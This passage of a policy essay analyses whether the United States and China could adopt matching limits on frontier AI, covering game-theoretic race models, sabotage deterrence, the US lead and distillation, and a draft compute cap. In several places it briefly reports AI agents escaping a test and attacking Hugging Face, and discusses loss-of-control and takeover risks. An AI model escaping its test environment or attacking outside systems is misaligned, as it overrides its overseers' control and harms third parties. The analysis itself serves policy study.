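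Trump's language shifted during the campaign. In mid-September he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. At a rally in Arizona on 14 October, he said that superintelligence could become "too 'super'" and needed watching, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Electoral pressure might explain the October remark, but it is a weaker explanation for the November one, because the midterms were over by then. He did not, in either remark, endorse a limit on what American companies may train.

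China's leaders face no such elections, but they watch public order closely, and that gives them a domestic motive of another kind.

### How Chinese officials and advisers see the danger

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in September. His first concern was social stability, which deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" might undermine. His second was cyber threats, including the theft of personal data. Thorbecke notes that he did not mention human extinction. Chen called for global cooperation on risks and warned against letting one country monopolise AI power, an obvious reference to the United States.

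Two months later the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went much further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing AI development. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet that authoritative, according to jacquesthibs. The article appeared on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump, so it may have been a signal, or it may have been only the journal's view, as some readers thought.

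Several Chinese scientists have held the stronger position for longer. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". It also quotes Zeng Yi telling the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of extinction in both the short and long term. MIRI was looking for encouraging examples, so its collection doesn't show how common these views are in Beijing. But Zeng has made a similar case in China Daily, a state newspaper. His article *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", calls for an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance, and says that countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent the reckless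 development of superintelligence in the absence of rules.

Greater obligations for advanced countries suit China well enough while the United States leads. Chinese officials and state media were hostile when American companies suggested slowing down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes China Daily comparing the proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. In a negotiation, a government most worried about deepfakes, which don't require a frontier model, will ask for different rules from one most worried about an AI that escapes control.

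### Freezing a lead or slowing the leader

Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an American effort to assert technological dominance. That suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace development, and he says a coordinated strategy could preserve America's lead. In September, Trump put that lead at about a year. If both countries stopped at their current levels, the United States would stay ahead.

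The follower also has a selfish reason to want limits. Suppose an agreement set a fixed ceiling on AI capabilities, and American developers were already near it. They would have to slow down, while Chinese companies could keep improving until they reached the same level, partly by learning from the Americans' published methods and outputs.

A freeze at current levels favours the United States, while a common ceiling favours China. Each government can justify its preferred limit on safety grounds, so the other has good reason to check who gains. Even if Beijing supported a ceiling in order to catch up, the ceiling would still stop both countries' companies from training the most dangerous systems, provided it were set low enough and both obeyed it. It is harder to find a ceiling that each side thinks leaves it no worse off than an unrestricted race.

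### Collusion between nuclear rivals

Enemies have cooperated for selfish reasons before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while keeping their own and continuing to arm against each other. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain this cooperation.

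Coe and Vaynman's theory starts from the fact that most countries would rather go without nuclear weapons if their neighbours do too, so they comply voluntarily under a "grand bargain". A few want the weapons regardless, and somebody has to coerce them. A superpower that does this alone may lose an ally while its rival does nothing and gains the advantage. The superpowers therefore collude, which lets them share the burden and protects each from exploitation by the other. They can do this only because few countries need coercing. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers changed their minds about proliferation because newly nuclear allies had become harder to manage, France for Washington and China for Moscow. They also tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the non-proliferation treaty, and concluded that the regime had substantially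 reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Historians have questioned part of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that the superpowers reached agreement mainly because the Soviet Union had achieved strategic parity, which left each side vulnerable to the other. He thinks Moscow worried far more about West Germany than about China. Applied to AI, Coe and Vaynman's account suggests that Washington and Beijing might cooperate once third parties became a nuisance to both. If Nuti is right, they might first need to feel roughly equal and vulnerable to each other, and an American president who believes the United States is a year ahead in AI probably doesn't feel that way.

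### Does collusion work when the third party is a company?

The theory carries over best to misuse. The two governments could agree to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, criminals and perhaps smaller states, while their own developers went on competing. This would restrict companies somewhat, for example by forbidding them to publish the parameters of certain models. The burden would fall mostly on China, because its developers increasingly promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while leading American companies such as Anthropic keep theirs closed. Terrorists would not join a grand bargain, so the governments would have to rely on controlling the supply of these capabilities.

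Supply is hard to control when suppliers compete. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) finds that nuclear technology spreads more slowly when suppliers form a cartel, and that great-power competition makes such cartels harder to hold together. American and Chinese AI developers are now competing for users around the world, and their governments are encouraging them.

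Coe and Vaynman's theory partly fits the frontier developers, because a company can resemble a troublesome ally that adds to its government's strength and also defies it. France's bomb arguably helped the West deter Moscow but reduced Washington's control over its own alliance. Washington could do without that bomb, however, because it had thousands of its own. It has no comparable stock of AI outside the companies, and Bessent's description of the laboratories as "our shield" reflects that dependence. For the United States, limiting frontier developers would be closer to cutting its own arsenal than to keeping a weapon from a third party, and the theory does not explain why rivals would agree to that.

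It is also unclear whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Julia Macdonald raised this question about nuclear weapons in her 2017 review, and events since then have not been encouraging. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is eroding even existing nuclear cooperation.

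### Growth, weapons and investors

The motives against limits are easier to document because politicians often state them. Trump has told Americans not to kill the golden goose, meaning the boom in AI and data centres, which he attributes to America's lead. Beijing also wants growth from AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets a penetration rate for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could pursue much of that with models well below the frontier, so a cap on the strongest systems would conflict less with the plan than a general slowdown would.

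Military advantage is harder to set aside. The same general-purpose model can write software for a bank and help plan a cyber operation, so a limit on commercial training also limits what the armed forces can buy, unless they build their own models. Johnson said that rushing regulation into law would lose the race to China and threaten "every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

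Investors would lose money too, because they have valued AI companies on the expectation that models will keep improving, and a credible cap would quickly cut those values. The losses would reach retirement savings in the United States and, in China, the shareholders of companies such as Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Governments tax profits, salaries and capital gains, so their revenue would fall. Washington also arranged a direct interest in chip sales when Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds from Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

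These costs would arrive early and fall on well-organised groups, while the main benefit would be an accident that never happened. That gives opponents a large political advantage even if the expected benefits exceed the costs. The competitive argument, which Trump likes to put as "Whoever wins AI wins", also has a gap, because it assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Cruz's preference for American robots likewise assumes that they would follow American orders, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't follow them, even though they came from an American company.

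### Do leading companies want rules that shut out competitors?

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace in September, Vice President Vance told reporters that he found it odd to see so many pioneering AI companies begging the government to regulate them. It looked to him a bit like a Trojan horse. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the suspicion as one of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The argument is that OpenAI or Anthropic could afford lawyers, audits and testing teams, while smaller competitors might have to close. Chinese state media make a similar criticism, with China as the excluded competitor.

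The charge that leading AI companies support regulation for their own advantage is serious. Compliance often has a large fixed cost, which a big company can spread over more revenue. Leading companies would also benefit from a truce that let them spend less on racing each other. Amodei acknowledges that his company's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, and that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition authorities are rightly suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back.

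Whether Sacks's fear is justified depends on what the rule does. A limit that applies only to the largest training runs would not affect most small companies. A start-up that builds products on somebody else's model never comes close to 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bills. A fixed ceiling would hurt the leaders, because they could not go past it while challengers caught up. Expensive licences for every developer would do what Sacks fears, and a threshold that nobody updates as computing gets cheaper might do the same.

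Some of the people giving the warnings also have little to gain from protecting American incumbents. Yao and Zeng work in China. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of similar dangers, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Their independence makes regulatory capture a poor explanation for the whole movement, though it doesn't prove them right about the danger.

To guard against capture, governments can write the rules themselves instead of letting the leading companies choose the terms. Thorbecke argues that policymakers should demand transparency about present risks rather than let companies set their own pace. An international limit might offer some extra protection, because Beijing would have strong reason to object to a clause that merely secured Anthropic's or OpenAI's market share, and Washington would look just as hard for favours to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

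## Does rivalry rule out a mutual limit?

Even if both governments wanted their companies to slow down, each might refuse a limit for fear that the other would promise restraint and then race ahead. People who think this fear makes a limit impossible usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, a case in game theory in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether AI fits that case depends largely on how much each government fears an accident and how soon a country that slowed down would lose its lead.

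### Two governments and a shared accident

Suppose Washington and Beijing each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because both spend heavily and neither gains on the other.

Washington is better off racing whatever Beijing does. Racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if Beijing holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if Beijing races. The same is true for Beijing, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

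Now suppose that racing can cause an accident that hurts both countries, whoever is responsible. Let the expected loss to each (the chance of the accident times the damage) be 1.5 if one country races and 2 if both do. Washington's payoffs are then as follows, and Beijing's mirror them.

| Washington | Beijing | Payoff before accident cost | Accident cost | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 0 | 3 |
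| Races | Restrains | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Restrains | Races | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If Beijing restrains, Washington now does better by restraining too, because 3 is more than 2.5. If Beijing races, Washington still does better by racing, because 0 is more than −0.5. The right choice therefore depends on what Washington expects. Let p be the probability, in Washington's judgment, that Beijing will restrain:

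expected payoff from restraining = 3p − 0.5(1 − p) = 3.5p − 0.5

expected payoff from racing = 2.5p + 0(1 − p) = 2.5p

Restraining is better when 3.5p − 0.5 is greater than 2.5p, or when p is greater than 0.5. If each government thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to restrain, both will. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma. Good information about the rival is much more useful here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a government would want to race even if it knew the other was restraining.

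The 50 percent threshold depends entirely on the numbers chosen. With accident losses of 1.2 and 1.6, each government would need to be more than 75 percent confident. With losses of 2 and 2.5, confidence above one third would be enough. If the expected loss from one country's racing were below 1, racing would again be the best response to restraint, and the limit would collapse.

The example also assumes that both governments see the same danger. Trump said in September that he was not at all worried about losing control of AI. A president who expects almost no harm from an accident is still in the first version of the game, and if Beijing knows this, it has no good reason to hold back either. The example also leaves out America's lead and assumes that companies obey, although a government could intend to keep its promise while one of its developers secretly broke it.

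The example is too pessimistic because it leaves out that real governments choose repeatedly. They can begin with a small limit and resume racing if the other side cheats. That threat can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players care enough about later rounds.

### Why a race makes the winner careless

Racing is also a matter of degree, since a developer can race with more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions competitors will take when the first to finish gets most of the reward.

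In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

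A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

By cutting its precautions slightly, a team improves its chance of winning but makes its AI more dangerous if it does win. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level alone. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the equilibrium safety level is

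s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams lower it because each team is then less likely to win. A team that probably won't win has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be, and it gains as much as before from moving up the field.

The table gives the risk of disaster according to the paper's formulas when μ = 1, meaning that full precautions set a team back by as much as the largest possible difference in capability between teams.

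| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to see when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking chances. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, just low enough that the second team doesn't find it worthwhile to compete. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes very few precautions, though it might have taken more if it hadn't known how close its rival was.

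At lower enmity, however, as in the last column, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because a larger group is more likely to include a strong and careful team. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five.

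The model gives some support to Americans who want a large lead, because a leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win. It also suggests a drawback to inspections, which might show two rivals that they are nearly level. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that coordination could move them away from a dangerous equilibrium. If an inspector confirms that a rival has stopped racing, a government has a reason for caution that the model leaves out.

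A more basic limitation of the model is that, at the highest level of enmity, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A government might reasonably think human extinction would be much worse than losing to China or the United States.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people across most tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against extending such a project to superintelligence. They accept two of their opponents' premises, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing to build superintelligence is too dangerous.

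To have a decisive advantage over China, the United States would need to be able to defeat a nuclear power without suffering nuclear retaliation. Beijing would see a project with that goal as a threat to its existence. It might attack American data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies stole the work, but preventing the theft would give Beijing more reason to attack.

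An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower America's, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because the AI would have to improve very quickly to outrun every rival, leaving its developers little time to work out how to control it. Even if they did, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and everybody else in the United States. The project might then end American democracy, even though its supporters had justified it as a defence of democracy.

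Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table lists each pair in the reverse of the usual order, but these are the values that fit their text.) If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, a country should cooperate when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), which is when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

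They also describe a case that points the other way. Suppose Washington is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that wants to survive will then go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of Chinese development below 10 percent, so Washington would need to be more than 90 percent confident in Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the 10 percent leaves out the risk of war and of a domestic seizure of power. Much of the disagreement about trust depends on how large those risks are.

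The main objection is that a trust dilemma is only one of the possible situations. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leading country and a lagging one, each of which either races, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses. The model has four kinds of outcome, depending on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, the severity of a catastrophe and how uncertain the technology is. When a catastrophe would be severe enough, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. When it would be less severe and the countries are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, the countries sometimes face a trust dilemma, but sometimes the leader prefers to pause and the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

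Americans who oppose a limit tend to fear that China, as the laggard, would want to race even if it fully trusted the United States. In that case, reassuring Beijing would not help. It would need a reward for restraint, a penalty for racing, or a greater fear of catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the fear is growing. They cite warnings from scientists and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll and campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Their evidence also covers only the views of scientists and the public, while Trump and Xi would make the decision.

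Katzke and Futerman's premises also limit their argument. As they acknowledge, most American politicians want a general technological lead over China, not a race to superintelligence. Bessent's case for keeping American laboratories ahead, for instance, doesn't depend on a single breakthrough that would defeat China's armed forces. Someone who expects AI to bring steady economic and military gains can want to race without accepting that the race would probably lead to war.

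### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If reassurance isn't enough, a government might try threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain rivals instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

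Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a theory of deterrence named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that saw its rival making a bid for AI dominance would start by spying on the project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If this didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. According to the theory, neither side would try to build superintelligence alone, because each expects this response.

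Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists, because data centres are hard to protect. Missiles can reach buildings above ground. Putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave it vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

Supporters of deterrence by threat of sabotage want rival governments to agree on quite a lot, even though deterrence seems to remove the need for an agreement. They want each side to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities, and give the other enough access to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They also mention joint off-switches. The threat of sabotage could therefore become the penalty for breaking a mutual limit, and a developer might accept inspectors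 more readily if the alternative was a cyberattack on its data centre.

The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns of military escalation and expects sabotage to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. It adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Tension over Taiwan makes escalation more worrying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

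Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a company that blames a software bug for its sabotaged run learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A company could also wrongly blame Chinese hackers for a bug and ask its government to retaliate. AI agents that escape from a test, like those that attacked Hugging Face, could cause the same confusion.

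### How much of a lead does the United States have?

The fear of going first rests on the claim that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk concludes instead that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, partly because Chinese developers get so much of their progress from American ones.

Chinese companies can save effort by following closely behind American ones. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies can read American research, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data for less a few months after American companies paid full price for it. They can also use distillation, which CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes as putting questions to one model and using its answers to train another. Many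 companies legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distill American models without permission.

Chinese companies copy American AI models on a large scale. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) described a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Both counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

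The ChinaTalk analysis combines figures from the research group Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, with its author's judgments, and the figures and judgments are not equally reliable.

| Figure | Value | Source | How solid it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's lag behind released US models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI | Measured from benchmark scores |
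| Extra US lead from unreleased models | 2 months | ChinaTalk | The author's personal estimate |
| Compute advantage of the top US developers | About 16 times | Institute for Progress | An estimate that includes computing power Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Lead that this compute should produce | About 13 months | Institute for Progress | Calculated from how capability has grown with compute |
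| Lead that China regains by distillation | About 6.5 months | Institute for Progress | Modelled from a few experiments |
| Lead if China could not draft | 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk | The measured lag plus the distillation estimate |

Only the seven-month lag is a measurement, and it has weaknesses. Epoch combines many tests into a single score, and the scores have wide margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6, with a range of about 141 to 147. Leading American models took seven or eight months on average to gain roughly that six-point difference between March 2023 and December 2025. Averaging over many models reduces this uncertainty. But the comparison includes models only up to December 2025, and Epoch dates each one by its public release, though companies may have been using it internally for months.

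Other estimates of the lag are similar. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese models were behind by several months or more. Hindustan Times puts the gap at about three to six months.

The compute figure is less certain and depends on whether countries or developers are being compared. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve estimated that the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity. That leaves at most 26 percent for China, so the national advantage is at least about three to one, and possibly much more. This national ratio isn't directly comparable with a ratio of 16 between the leading developers.

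The value of distillation is the hardest to estimate. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This shows that distillation works well for small models, but not how many months it saves a company trying to match the best American system. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without it. That proportional increase is close to the Institute for Progress estimate, though Khan starts from a smaller gap.

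The estimates appear to confirm one another, since 13 months minus 6.5 is close to the seven that Epoch measured. But ChinaTalk's author thinks the true gap is about nine months, counting unreleased models, and suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5. If both are right, China would be more than 15 months behind without drafting, and something besides compute, perhaps better American researchers or data, must explain the months beyond 13. If 13 months is right and the true gap is nine, China has regained only about four months by drafting.

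### What would happen if the United States slowed down alone?

ChinaTalk discusses two ways to slow down. The government could restrict inputs to development, such as how much compute companies use or how far they automate AI research. Alternatively, companies could keep building but wait longer before releasing each new model.

Restricting compute would reduce the United States' lead less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. As a rough calculation, if a 16-fold compute advantage (four doublings) is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same, one doubling is worth 3.25 months. If American developers gave up half their compute, their expected lead would fall from 13 months to 9.75, or to about three months after subtracting 6.5 for distillation. If they gave up three-quarters, the same subtraction would leave no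 lead.

That calculation keeps the value of distillation fixed, but slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy. This is a large part of why ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose some, but probably not all, of its lead.

If American companies waited another six months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would get their material for distillation six months later. American developers would meanwhile keep improving their systems in private, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. But a release delay would not limit development, and it would not have stopped OpenAI's internal research model from attacking Hugging Face.

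If ChinaTalk is right, the payoffs at the start of this section are too low for Washington when it restrains alone. There, a country that restrains alone gets only 1 because it falls behind. Suppose instead that the United States keeps its lead and gets 2. Subtracting 1.5 for accidents leaves 0.5 if it restrains while China races, which is better than the 0 from mutual racing. Washington would then do best by restraining, whatever Beijing did.

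Many people in Washington would not accept that conclusion. David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. His estimate is almost the same as ChinaTalk's. The disagreement is about how much of that lead the country can safely give up. Sacks's position looks stronger if recursive self-improvement occurs, because a few months' head start could then become a very large gap in capability.

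Sceptics also doubt that China would slow down in return. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call to prohibit it. That sum is less alarming when compared with American companies' spending plans. Chan testified that Alibaba would spend it over three years, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

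Chinese companies might also learn to do without American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI division from distilling other companies' systems. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that he thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. If other companies follow ByteDance, an American slowdown will hold China back less than past figures suggest.

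Some of the ways that trailing developers learn from leading ones are also hard to stop. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers change jobs, gossip, and reconstruct methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. Chinese companies could therefore learn something from unreleased American models if word got out that they worked.

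A better test of the estimates may be under way. Anthropic has said its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the cut lasts and distillation is worth 6.5 months, China should fall further behind over the next year or so. If the gap stays at about seven months despite the cut, Chinese progress depends less on American models than ChinaTalk believes, and slowing down alone would be riskier.

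The size of the American lead also depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago American models were at China's present level from how long China will take to reach America's present level. Epoch's seven-month figure measures the first. If American developers stopped completely, China could take more or less than seven months to catch up, and it would then have to work out further advances itself with far less compute. The lead would still run out eventually. Amodei concedes this in the essay that sets out his plan for pacing, where he writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

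The United States may never consider its lead over China large enough to slow AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that how safe Americans feel depends more on anxiety about China than on benchmark results, so if the lead grows, they may come to see the larger lead as the minimum they need.

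Beijing has reasons not to follow an American slowdown. Kendra Schaefer, a Chinese technology policy researcher at Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. China would also get some of the safety benefits of American restraint without promising anything. Washington could address this by making part of its slowdown temporary and offering to extend it only if Beijing adopted a matching limit before the American lead ran out.

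## What exactly would companies be forbidden or required to do?

The United States and China would have to agree on what to measure before they could adopt matching limits. Existing proposals use the computing power that goes into a model, the time a company waits before using one model to build the next, or the model's capabilities. Some people want to ban superintelligence outright, but a ban would also need a measurable threshold so that companies would know where to stop.

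| Kind of limit | What it measures | Where the line falls | Who decides | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Operations used in training | 10^24 in the most detailed draft, 10^21 to 10^27 in others | In that draft, an international body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Better algorithms, or hidden chips |
| Speed limit | Days before a new model may help build its successor | 60 to 90 in the main proposal | Congress, with an agency that could extend the wait | Calling its work safety research |
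| Capability threshold | How well a model predicts text, plus other tests | No number yet | Nobody named | Improving the model after the first stage of training |
| Prohibition | Progress towards superintelligence, in practice through compute and research topics | Well short of superintelligence | The states that sign | Working in secret, or moving to a country that hasn't signed |

### MIRI's draft agreement and the arithmetic of a cap

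*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft of a compute cap. The paper is by members of the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members must all enforce the same limits on every company in their territory.

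| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time to reach the threshold with 16 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed | 18 days | 7 hours |
| Above 10^22 | The company needs approval and accepts monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited | 6 months | 3 days |
| New model, above 10^24 | Prohibited | 5 years | 29 days |

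The times assume, as before, chips that perform 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent use. For 16 chips, the sum is

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A thousand chips manage 4 × 10^17 operations a second and get there in 2.5 million seconds, about a month.

This is why the draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. Anyone who trained in secret on a smaller cluster would need years to reach the main cap. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume 50 percent use of the chips and a less precise kind of arithmetic that runs about twice as fast.

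The limit on further training is the weak point. By the draft's own assumptions, 16 unmonitored chips could perform 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model in about ten weeks. Many capable models are already free to download, so someone with half a million dollars could use one to break the rule in that time. Catching that person would depend more on informants and sales records than on satellite pictures of data centres.

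The middle band would be the most demanding for a company that obeys. Suppose it wants to use 5 × 10^22 operations to train a customer-service model. It would first have to submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only training methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. That body could also make exceptions, even above the cap, for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

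Companies would object that inspections would reveal their trade secrets to a rival state's officials. Under the draft, inspectors would work under supervision, with a log of what they viewed, and could not remove data or storage devices. But they could still remember useful ideas. A Chinese inspector could also refuse an American company's run for commercial reasons, or an American inspector could refuse a Chinese company's, and the company would then depend on its own government to contest the refusal.

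### Where to draw the line, and how it moves

The cap of 10^24 is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times as much compute to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead and leave a wide margin for error.

Other proposals set very different thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was one of the first attempts to write treaty text. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives that treaty's threshold as 10^21 operations and lists other proposals at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. Two of the newer plans compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) put the ban at 10^27, a million times higher than Miotti and Wasil did. Both also cap how fast a data centre may compute. One sets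 the maximum at 10^19 operations a second. At 40 percent use, a data centre of that size would need about eight years to reach 10^27, so in practice its owners would reach the speed cap long before the total.

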